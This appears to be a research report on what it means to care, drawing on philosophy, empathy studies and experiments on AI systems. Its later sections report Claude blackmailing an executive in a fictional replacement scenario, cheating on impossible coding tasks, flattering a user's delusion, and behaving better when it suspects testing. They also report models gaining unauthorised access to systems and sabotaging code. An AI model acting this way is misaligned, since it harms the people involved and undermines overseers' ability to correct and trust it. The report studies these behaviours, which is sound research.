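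Many people would still think something was missing. In *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse*, Hildebrand imagines a friend who visits you in hospital and explains that he didn't feel like coming but thought it was the right thing to do. Most of us would rather he came because he cared about us. Hildebrand replies, on Kant's behalf, that it matters more whether the friend recognises other people's worth and is consistently committed to their well-being. Such a friend might lack caring feelings that day but could still value your well-being for its own sake.

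### Compassion without shared distress

Sharing someone's distress can even make it harder to help them. Driver gives the example of a doctor who has to decide which of many injured patients to treat first. If he felt all their fear and pain, he would be too overwhelmed to help them. Without feeling these things himself, he can still want them to recover and work all night to save them.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues more broadly that empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, is a poor guide to what one should do. It directs attention to one person at a time, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to oneself. It also doesn't scale with the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the suffering of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as that of one. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means wanting others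 to do well and reasoning about how to help them. For example, an adult can comfort a child who is frightened of a barking dog without feeling afraid.

One of Bloom's main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Students heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About three quarters of the students asked to imagine her feelings moved her ahead, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

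This experiment supports Bloom's claim about bias, but not his preference for compassion over shared feeling. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feelings for someone, such as sympathy and tenderness, which this report calls empathic concern. The students may have been unfair because they felt compassion for Sheri, whether or not they shared her suffering. Reason must therefore correct compassion too, as Bloom's phrase "rational compassion" implies.

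Training studies provide better evidence that compassion and shared distress differ. In a 2014 study, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained a group of women first in empathy and then in compassion. In the empathy training, they practised sharing other people's suffering. In the compassion training, they practised feeling warmth and goodwill, first towards people close to them and then towards others, including strangers. A second group learned memory techniques instead. Before the training and after each stage, the women watched short films of people suffering while in a scanner and rated their own feelings.

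After the empathy training, the women reported more shared feeling and more negative emotion. Their anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which often respond to other people's pain, also became more active. After the compassion training, their negative emotions returned to about their original level and their positive emotions increased. Activity rose in different regions, including the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which often respond to reward and affection. The memory group did not show these changes.

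The women always did the empathy training first, so some of the later improvement might have come from recovering after an upsetting exercise. But an earlier study by the same team used compassion training alone and also found an increase in positive feelings in response to others' distress. The women also knew what feelings they were meant to practise, which may have affected their ratings.

A person could enjoy feeling warm while watching someone suffer and do nothing to help, so the feeling isn't necessarily concern. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer therefore measured helping in another experiment. Participants guided a character through a maze to a treasure and could use their own keys to open gates for another player. After a short compassion course, participants helped more often than before, while those who took a memory course did not. So compassion training can increase helping as well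 as pleasant feelings, at least in a game where helping requires little sacrifice.

In these studies, the people who learned compassion wanted others to be free of suffering, but the warmth they felt was different from the distress they saw on the screen. This is fairly good evidence that concern doesn't require feeling what the other person feels, but it is no evidence that concern can exist without any feeling, because the training worked by cultivating one.

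## What it means to care: conduct, motive and feeling

Compassion training can increase both warmth and helping. People call both of these "care", along with the wish for someone's good, which may link the two. Patients with vmPFC damage show why the distinction matters, since several of them wrote sympathetically about a grieving man but then offered him no extra money. Much of the debate about whether AI can care comes from using one word for all three.

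### Three senses of care and four people

*Caring conduct* is action that is likely to benefit another person, whatever the helper's aim. If the action had to be aimed at the other person's good, all caring conduct would include a caring motive by definition.

Someone has a *caring motive* when another person's good counts in their decisions for its own sake, even if nothing else they want depends on it.

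*Caring feeling* is feeling warmth or sorrow on another person's account. Empathic concern combines this feeling with the motive.

Suppose the telephone salesman spends half an hour letting the widow talk about her late husband. She is lonely, and the conversation helps her. Taken alone, that half-hour is caring conduct, but it is part of a fraud in which she will lose her savings.

A nurse near the end of a double shift is too tired to feel anything for one of her patients. She still turns him every two hours to prevent bedsores, and goes back to check a dose that looked wrong, because she is committed to getting him well.

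A woman loves a friend whose mother has just died. She thinks he shouldn't be alone, so she fills his flat with visitors, but he needs a quiet week.

A torturer can tell from a prisoner's breathing how much pain she is in. He uses this knowledge to hurt her more, and eases off only when she is about to faint, because he needs her conscious to answer questions.

| | Understands the other person | Caring conduct | Caring motive | Caring feeling |
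|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con artist | Yes | Only in part | No | No |
| Exhausted nurse | Well enough | Yes | Yes | Not that night |
| Loving friend | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Torturer | Yes | No | No | No |

The torturer understands his victim far better than the woman understands her grieving friend, yet he doesn't care about his victim in any sense. Caring conduct does require some understanding, and the woman's visitors do harm because they lack it. The nurse is a less clear case than the table suggests, because her feelings are only dulled for a night and may be why she first committed herself to her patients. These invented examples can show that the words "motive" and "feeling" mean different things, but not that motive and feeling separate in real brains.

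### What separates a motive from conduct

A volunteer on a helpline for bereaved people might say exactly what the salesman says to the widow, but the two would act differently if circumstances changed. If the widow mentioned that her son now controls all her money, the salesman would end the call, because he was comforting her only to make a sale. The volunteer would stay on the line, because she wants the widow to feel less alone.

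The best evidence of a caring motive is therefore help that continues when it is demanding, unobserved or unrewarded. Lockwood's experiment with vmPFC patients nearly met these conditions, since the work was tiring and the help was anonymous. But the researchers could see every choice, and some participants may have worked to impress them. Persistence is also an imperfect sign of caring. A man may give anonymously for years only to quiet his guilt, and a devoted mother may stop helping her son because she is exhausted.

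The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, defines love, roughly, as "a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what is loved". An employer who pays for her driver's back treatment only so that he can keep driving does not love him in this sense. Frankfurt thinks the core of love lies in the will, meaning what a person is set on and what she treats as a reason to act. Strong feelings often accompany love, but its core, in his view, is "neither affective nor cognitive". He discusses a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one. Bernard Williams had argued that if the man looks for a general principle that permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt replies that if the man loves her, the right number of thoughts is zero, because her need is already his reason to save her.

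Frankfurt therefore disagrees both with Kennett, who bases moral concern on reason, and with those who base it on feeling. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he argues that morality can't rest on reason alone, partly because we don't respond to wrongdoers as we do to people who reason badly. On his view, the exhausted nurse has a disinterested concern for her patient, though he would call it charity rather than love if she would do the same for anyone in that bed.

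Frankfurt also distinguishes caring about something from wanting it. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the urge disappears, but a person who cares about something wants to keep wanting it, and tries to revive the desire if it fades. For example, the nurse might notice that she has begun to think of the man as a list of tasks, and ask him about his grandchildren.

Frankfurt's account of caring requires people to examine their own desires, which he thinks small children and animals don't do. On this account, a two-year-old who hurries to comfort her crying father would not care about him in the full sense. She could still give weight to his well-being for its own sake, which is all that this report means by a caring motive.

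In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) argues that someone could want another person's good for its own sake without wanting it for *that person's* sake. An uncle might want all his nieces to do well in the way a collector wants a complete set. If one of them fell ill, he would be frustrated but not sad for her. Darwall thinks that caring about someone also includes being disposed to feel sadness, fear and joy on her behalf and to pay attention to how she is, reactions that a bare desire for her good doesn't explain.

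The nurse can meet Darwall's requirement because she would feel for her patient if she were rested, but a being that never felt anything could not meet it, even if it always gave great weight to people's good. Frankfurt's account leaves more room to say that such a being cares. Whether a motive without any feeling counts as care is therefore partly a dispute about the word. Darwall's point also matters in practice, because the uncle might not notice that a niece was unhappy until it showed in her exam results.

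Darwall also separates what is good for a person from what the person wants. A depressed person may prefer to stay in bed while admitting that an evening with friends would do him good. Going along with that preference may please him without being caring conduct. But Darwall thinks we owe adults respect as well as care, which limits how hard we may push them for their own good.

### Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather on medical care

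*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI in medical care is "impossible, immoral, or both". The argument has five main steps.

1. Patients do better when a clinician empathises with them.
2. This benefit depends on the patient's sense that someone is following her emotions as she speaks and is worried about her.
3. Such empathy requires an emotional being who resonates with the patient and attends to her in order to help.
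4. AI can only infer what the patient feels from data and rules, and has no intention to help her.
5. So AI can't provide clinical empathy, and offering an imitation is wrong if it deceives patients or lowers what people expect from human carers.

The first two steps draw on studies of doctors and patients. Patients often begin with emotional hints. A woman might say anxiously that her headache keeps coming back, and give the details only once she senses that the doctor understands why it matters to her. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried about them. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they were diagnosed sought treatment and support more actively.

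In all these examples, the benefit depends on the patient's impression of the doctor, so a doctor who felt nothing but gave the right impression might have done as much good. Montemayor and colleagues partly accept this. They write that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning that the doctor need not have any particular inner experience. That statement is hard to reconcile with their remark that people who empathise have a sense of something happening to them, but it suggests that they think AI lacks something closer to a caring motive than to a caring feeling. They would reject even a conscious machine if it lacked the motivation that comes from engaging with people emotionally.

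The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which has the least support. Montemayor and colleagues state that AI lacks the agency and motivation needed to help anyone except by accident. But if developers have trained and tested a system to help patients, its help isn't accidental. Reliable help may still not amount to a caring motive, but anyone claiming this would have to explain what a motive requires and why no AI could meet that requirement.

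They also warn of "psychopathic" machines that understand emotions without sharing them. On average, psychopathic people seem to be slightly worse than others at cognitive empathy, but the comparison relies on the claim that they are very good at it. The telephone salesman is dangerous both because he doesn't share the widow's fear and because he wants her money. A machine without feelings need not have a similar aim.

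Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI might offer emotional support as a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their feelings, provided they know what it is. But they object to calling this empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. By that definition, an AI system could be empathetic without feeling anything.

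### Perry on the cost of empathy

The neuroscientist Anat Perry is more concerned with what people learn from receiving empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote two arguments from Perry's *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). First, people who know that AI wrote a sympathetic message can't sense that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. Second, human empathy is demanding and limited, so people who receive it can tell that they matter to someone. They can't tell this from AI's sympathy, because AI spends no time or emotion on them.

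Suppose a colleague with two small children gives up her Saturday to help you clear your late father's house. Someone indifferent to you probably wouldn't have done that, so you have reason to expect her help again. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry describes empathy as a "costly signal" of this kind. She reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

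Perry's argument, like the test for a caring motive, treats a sacrifice as evidence of what someone wants. The evidence is good only if there is no hidden reward. The salesman also gives up half an hour for the widow, but he expects to earn far more than his time is worth. A chatbot that is sympathetic today will probably be just as sympathetic tomorrow. But it would say much the same to anyone, so its kindness doesn't show that this user is special to it.

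If effort matters only as evidence, a person who never tired of helping could care just as much as one who did. People may also value the sacrifice itself, or being able to do the same in return. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) reports that Perry still considers it an open question where empathy's value comes from. She mentions people's limited capacity to care, reciprocity, and the physical experience of feeling another's pain as possible sources.

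Tagesson and Stenseke object that empathy can be valuable even if its recipient doesn't recognise it, as when a child doubts a loving parent. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The recipients would probably not value the hugs less if they learned this. But a hug still takes time and some courage, so the example doesn't show that people would value empathy that required nothing of the giver.

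Tagesson and Stenseke imagine a personalised AI that treats one user as more important than anyone else. This might make the user feel special, but if the company gives every customer such a system, this treatment is poor evidence that this particular user matters to anyone.

### Comfort without feeling

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom ask when AI's "expressions of empathy" do people good, and deliberately avoid the question of whether AI can be empathic (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024). A lonely man may feel better after a chatbot responds kindly to his account of a bad day, just as a novel can move him even though its characters don't exist. He may also tell the chatbot things he would hide from a friend, because he is less afraid of being judged.

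Inzlicht and colleagues think AI could avoid some of the faults of human empathy. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it with strangers and can unfairly favour someone they feel for, as the students did with Sheri Summers. When the researchers tried similar situations on ChatGPT, it consistently expressed sympathy but declined to favour the person it sympathised with. These were informal trials of one system, so they are weak evidence about AI in general.

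The article is also less positive than its title. Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, calls the title click-bait and describes the article mainly as a defence of AI against criticisms that Perry made first. He and his co-authors think it is dishonest to hide from people that sympathy comes from AI. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find their friends disappointing, or will leave comforting others to machines. They also worry that companies could use AI's apparent warmth to manipulate people.

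Unconditional sympathy can do harm. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he deserves his sister's share of an inheritance and plans to trick her out of it. If the chatbot tells him his feelings are valid and does not challenge the plan, he may feel understood, but the chatbot has encouraged him to exploit her. Expressing empathy is therefore not always caring conduct, because whether it does anyone good depends on what it leads people to do as well as how it makes them feel.

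### Three medical uses

Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, argue that no single set of abilities makes an AI system empathic. They list 17 distinctions that researchers draw, such as whether an empathiser must understand someone's beliefs, feel an appropriate emotion or act on it. They compare three medical uses and argue that the abilities a system needs depend on what it is for.

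| | Question answerer | Care assistant | Care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Answers medical questions online | Reminds an older person to take medicine | Gives therapy or treats a long-term illness |
| Purpose | The patient accepts good advice and will ask again | The patient gets help suited to her needs and feels comfortable with it | The patient feels truly cared for, without being misled |
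| Understanding needed | Perhaps only whether the patient feels good or bad | Detailed knowledge of beliefs and feelings, and sometimes of what the patient can see | Similar detail, gained partly through the system's own feelings |
| Feelings and motives | None, though imitating them may help | None, though imitating them may help | Real feelings about the patient and a motive to help |

A care assistant that guides a confused man home, for example, has to know whether he has noticed the traffic lights, but it doesn't have to worry about him. In the senses defined above, the question answerer and the care assistant need only caring conduct. The care provider also needs the motive and the feeling, though that feeling need not match the patient's exactly.

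Schaich Borg and Read base the strict standard for care providers on some researchers' belief that patients benefit only if they sense real feelings in whoever treats them, and they accept that this belief may turn out to be false. If it is true, they write, nobody currently knows how to build a provider that meets the standard, or whether anyone ever will. They recommend labels for users, like those on food, listing which abilities a system has and which it lacks.

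Labels would also help with systems that understand people for someone else's benefit. Schaich Borg and Read describe a customer service AI that researchers programmed to say "Sorry, I know you must think I am stupid" when it made a mistake. The researchers expected this to make customers hold back their annoyance and keep cooperating. This may be harmless, but the system uses its understanding of people's feelings much as the telephone salesman does.

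### Where the disagreement remains

Many of these claims are compatible. Inzlicht and colleagues claim that AI's words can do people good, which concerns conduct. Montemayor and colleagues claim that AI has no intention to help and can't resonate with patients, which concerns motive and feeling. Perry's argument concerns what recipients can learn about a giver's motive from the effort that empathy takes, and Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone makes an effort for them. Both sides also think it is wrong to deceive users about the source of the empathy they receive.

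They disagree even less when AI supports a human clinician. *Why care resists coding* objects mainly to AI that replaces people in dealing with patients, and much less to AI that assists a clinician who remains responsible. A doctor worried about her patient could use AI to find clearer words for a difficult letter. She would supply the motive and the feeling, and the AI would improve her conduct.

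Montemayor and colleagues doubt that patients who know they are talking to AI will get the full medical benefits of empathy, while Inzlicht and colleagues see signs that people can benefit from sympathy they believe is simulated. Researchers could test this by tracking patients' health as well as asking how they feel.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop asking one another for empathy, and stop giving it, once AI offers it constantly and unconditionally. That could happen even if the AI truly cared about its users.

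None of these papers shows whether something that feels nothing could want a person's good for its own sake. Inzlicht and colleagues set aside the question of real empathy, and Montemayor and colleagues largely assume that only an emotional being can have the motive to help.

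## What has been measured in AI systems: modelling people, seeming to care and acting well

Nobody has shown that an AI system wants a person's good for its own sake, and few experiments have tested whether one does. Most of the research is on language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn to predict text. Researchers have tested how well these models understand people, how caring their words seem, and what they do when they could gain something by harming someone.

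The best models do well on tests of understanding people, and readers often find their advice more considerate than advice written by people. Researchers can also change how models behave by altering their internal representations of emotions or by training them to give ethical advice. These results are about understanding and conduct, and they are weak evidence about motive and no evidence that a model feels anything.

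### Scores on tests of understanding

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave psychological tests to 11 language models in 2024 and compared the results with published scores from people. In the Strange Stories test, the models explained misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and attempts at persuasion. In the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, they chose the emotion that best fitted a described situation. Three models that could process images also tried to recognise emotions from photographs of eyes. The models also filled in the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people to rate their own feelings towards others.

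| Average score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (out of 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (eight-year-olds) |
| Emotions from situations (share correct) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| Emotions from eyes (share correct) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students) |
| Empathy questionnaire (out of 64) | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

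Williams and Rosman conclude that large language models "consistently outperformed humans" on cognitive empathy but had much less affective empathy. The scores only partly support the first claim. The people who took the Strange Stories test were all children, and the eight-year-olds scored highest. On the situations test, only GPT-4o clearly beat the students, and if the students' scores follow a bell curve, about one in five would still have beaten it. GPT-4o's lead on the eyes test was not statistically significant (P = 0.33), and the other two models did worse than people. Gemini recognised happiness only 6% of the time.

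The smallest models did badly on everything. TinyLlama averaged 0.38 out of 4 on the stories. Developers have released much stronger models since 2024, so today's best systems would probably score higher than any in the table. But high scores are hard to interpret because the tests are published, and a model's training text may include the questions or discussions of them. Williams and Rosman changed the order of the material, but that would not solve this problem.

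A model may also answer questions about a character's mind correctly but fail to use that knowledge when predicting or judging the character's behaviour. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with very short stories. In one, a woman picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the reader knows the crisps are mouldy. Most of the models correctly answered that she was unaware of the mould. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the can, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable. This resembles the difference between ability and propensity in psychopathy, although the likely cause here is a failure to connect two pieces of reasoning rather than a lack of interest in the woman.

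None of these tests involves a real conversation. A model that can name the emotion in a two-sentence story might not be able to follow someone's mood as she talks, so its test scores are a poor guide to how well it would understand her.

### Why a questionnaire can't detect feelings

Five of the 11 models scored 0 on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which has 16 statements, each rated from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). Half of the statements describe indifference to others, and researchers normally reverse the scores for these. Someone who answered "never" to every statement would therefore score 32. To score 0, a person would have to answer "never" to every statement about feeling for others and "always" to every statement about being indifferent to them.

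More likely, these models declined to rate feelings they said they didn't have, or the scoring left out the reversal. The paper's main text describes the total as a sum of the ratings and doesn't mention reversing any. In either case, a score of 0 doesn't indicate unusual coldness.

Even with perfect scoring, the questionnaire would not show whether a language model has feelings. People's ratings of themselves are useful because people can notice some of their own feelings, however imperfectly. A language model's answers depend on the text it learned from and on how its developers trained it to describe itself. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings, and could probably train the same model to describe itself as tender-hearted. Its score would rise, but that would not show that it had begun to feel anything. Williams and Rosman attribute the low scores to a lack of genuine emotional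 experience, and they may be right that the models have none, but the scores are not evidence for it.

### How caring AI's advice seems

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, studied readers' impressions instead. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. People wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The researchers told some participants that people had written all the advice, told others that AI had, and gave a third group no information. Each participant rated five pieces from 1 to 5, and the analysis included 641 people after exclusions.

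| How much readers agreed, on average | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| I would be satisfied with this advice | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| The author detects how the friend feels | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| The author seems to feel or have lived through something similar | about 3.4 | about 3.3 |
| The author seems motivated to engage with empathy | 3.92 | 4.23 |

Readers thought that GPT-4 understood the friend better than the human writers did and was more motivated to engage with her. Every difference was significant except the small one in shared emotion. What the researchers told participants about the author made little difference. Ratings were slightly lower when participants believed that AI had written the advice, but none of these differences met the study's threshold for significance. Festor and colleagues had instead predicted that labels would affect three of the four ratings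 and that perceived understanding would not differ. A second experiment with 500 people had similar overall results.

The comparison may make GPT-4 look better than it is. The human writers were study participants advising an imaginary friend, so they had little reason to make an effort. The researchers also chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and they took GPT-4's texts from a set in which it had been told to sound human.

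These results seem to count against Perry's view that people value sympathy less when they know it comes from AI, but the participants were judging advice meant for someone else. In an experiment by Rubin and colleagues, which Festor and colleagues describe, people shared an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. They found the reply less empathetic if they believed AI had written it, and many were willing to wait much longer for a reply from a person. People may care more about who is sympathising when the trouble is their own.

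The impression that someone is motivated is not evidence that they are, since the salesman's victims would presumably rate him highly for wanting to engage with them.

### Emotion representations inside a language model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model while it produces text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, did this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

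They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "loving" and "desperate". For each one, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. While Claude processed the stories, the researchers recorded its internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers. They then calculated what was distinctive about each emotion:

"desperate" vector = average activity for desperate stories − average activity across all the emotions

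They also removed patterns that occur in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity, and researchers can measure how far the activity lies along it at any moment.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same. Nobody had asked Claude whether the user was in danger, so this is some evidence that a model can register a person's situation unprompted, which the tests of understanding don't measure.

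To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to Claude's activity or subtracted them, a method called steering:

new activity = old activity + *s* × usual size of activity × emotion direction

With *s* = 0.05, the change is 5% of the usual size of the activity. A negative *s* suppresses the emotion.

They tried this in a fictional scenario in which Claude plays an AI assistant at a company. From the company's emails, it learns that it is about to be replaced, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing it, is having an affair.

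| Change to Claude's activity | How often it blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Strengthening the "desperate" vector also made Claude cheat more. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. The extra cheating sometimes came with no sign of desperation in Claude's writing, so its tone was not a reliable guide to what was influencing its behaviour.

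Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects were not simply a matter of good or bad moods. Suppressing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and Claude then expressed few moral doubts. This loosely resembles Blair's idea that unease holds people back from hurting others, although general nervousness is not the same as unease about a victim.

The "loving" vector is the closest to concern. It became more active as Claude was about to reply, whether the user was excited, frightened or rude. Strengthening it did not reliably improve Claude's conduct. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint more of them. Claude normally suggested, politely, that he was noticing coincidences. When the vector was strengthened, Claude told him that his art was a profound gift and encouraged the delusion. When it was weakened, Claude rejected the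 belief more bluntly. A friend who cared about the painter would have risked annoying him. Across a set of such tests, strengthening the vector made Claude tell people more of what they wanted to hear, which is also the fault of unconditional sympathy.

Steering also affected what Claude said it preferred. The researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583, so Claude says it would rather not do the salesman's job. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, enough for Claude to choose it about 77% of the time over one that had been equally preferred. But Claude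 gave up nothing by stating these preferences, so they are weaker evidence of a motive than the work that Lockwood's participants did for a stranger.

### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that the representations influence Claude's behaviour much as an emotion might influence a person's. They don't claim that Claude experiences them.

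This caution is reasonable because the vectors come from stories about invented characters, and Claude uses much the same ones for any speaker, including the user, the assistant or somebody called Person 1. A novelist can work out what a desperate man would do without being desperate, and Claude could be doing something similar when it writes the part of the assistant. But the assistant's actions are also Claude's, so blackmail would harm a real Kyle just as much if Claude were only writing a character.

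The representations also don't seem to last as human moods do. A grieving man is still sad while he asks about train times, but Claude's vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a signal that would track a character's hidden emotion throughout a conversation and found nothing convincing, though Claude can recover the information from earlier text when needed. This doesn't prove that Claude feels nothing, and steering experiments can't settle the question, because they would give the same results either way.

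The study also found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion along almost unrelated directions, although it organises both sets of emotions in a similar way. In people, by contrast, brain responses to their own pain and to other people's pain overlap. The comparison is rough, but Claude seems to keep track of a user's sadness without representing it as the assistant's own.

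### Training a model to give ethical advice

Steering temporarily changes a model that has already been trained. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would lastingly improve Claude's conduct in situations unlike those it had trained on. They tested models in fictional scenarios that gave an AI system a goal and a chance to advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

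Training Claude on similar scenarios in which the AI system refused to misbehave helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the refusals included careful reasoning about ethics. In the most efficient training, Claude advised users who faced dilemmas, and none of the earlier scenarios were included. In one example, an engineer who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

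| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (million tokens) | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 | 15% |
| Refusing, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advising people about their dilemmas | 3 | about 1% or less |

For the extra training to work, the advice had to be good. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

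The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct. Models trained to refuse in scenarios like the test improved on the test but not much on the audit. Another method trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training.

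All of these tests measure conduct. They are a little more informative about motive than a polite conversation would be, because the AI system in the story has something to gain by doing harm. But a system could decline to blackmail a man without caring about him. In a sample of its reasoning after the advice training, Claude rejects blackmail because it would violate Kyle's privacy, betray ethical principles and resist a legitimate company decision. Claude mentions that the threat could destroy his marriage, but gives most of its attention to acting with integrity. Kennett might see this as respect for reasons, and McGeer as attachment to an order. Neither would have to conclude that Claude wanted things to go well for Kyle. A written explanation also doesn't always reveal what caused the choice.

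Claude may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiment, because the finished version recognised such scenarios so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Kutasov's team chose models trained before the scenarios became public, so the models can't have read about them, but they could still have guessed that they were being tested. A model that thinks it is being tested also thinks it is being observed, so its good conduct is weaker evidence of a caring motive.

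### Good conduct in narrow contexts

In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, although a caring motive should not depend on a system's name. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training was partly tied to the character "Claude", and that the model otherwise falls back on what it learned from fiction about how AI systems behave. Even after training on the constitution, models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

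Later experience at the same company was also mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice training did carry over to a very different test, but Lindsey's account is a reason to doubt that success on a few tests shows a stable concern for people.

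Real incidents give further reason for doubt. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests for which it had deliberately removed some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". This seems similar to the neighbour who was sorry for the old woman but went home to watch football. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic presents case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other things.

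Models' motives may also become harder to infer from what they write. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want to know why such a model helped someone will increasingly have to look at its internal activity.

### Making another's state count as one's own

Two other lines of research try to build something closer to shared feeling. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu, Michael Vaiana and colleagues trained language models to have similar internal activity when processing a sentence about themselves and a matching sentence about someone else. The idea was that a model that represents others much as it represents itself would be less likely to deceive them.

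In the main test, a burglar asks which room contains the most valuable object. The model is supposed to want to keep that object, and it can send him to the wrong room. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in one small model and from 100% to 9% in a larger one. This is a large change, but in honesty rather than kindness, since most people would not think worse of a friend who lied to a burglar. The result could also mean that the models had become worse at keeping the burglar's aims apart from their own, a fault that might lead a helper to give others what she herself would want.

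Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man worked with much simpler systems in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents had an internal state, comparable to an energy level, and learned by trial and error to keep it within a healthy range. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the two states were coupled, so the agent's own state got worse when its partner's did. The agents learned to help when their states were coupled, but not when they could only observe their partner's state.

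That tests almost directly whether information about another's need is enough to produce help, and in these agents it was not. But the result follows largely from the design, because an agent that learns only to maintain its own energy has no reason to give any away, however much information it has about its partner.

The experiment changes what the agents are trying to achieve, so it gives better evidence about motive than most research on language models does. Still, the motive it creates is nearer to personal distress than to concern. A coupled agent feeds its partner because the partner's hunger disturbs the agent's own state. If the agent could cut the connection, it would be just as well protected, like the passer-by who saw the injured cyclist and hurried off.

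## Does accurate modelling suffice for care? The argument premise by premise

Simulated agents that could only observe a hungry partner gave it nothing. Many people suspect that AI systems in general will likewise understand us without caring about us, and they usually argue from psychological findings about humans. Their argument has five steps.

1. Some people model others accurately yet lack concern for them.
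2. So accurate modelling does not by itself produce concern.
3. In humans, something further produces it, such as affect or valuation.
4. AI systems are like humans in the relevant respect.
5. So an AI system that cares needs something beyond accurate modelling.

Modelling someone accurately means correctly predicting what she thinks, wants and feels, by any method. The second step is the best supported of the five, and it doesn't depend on the first.

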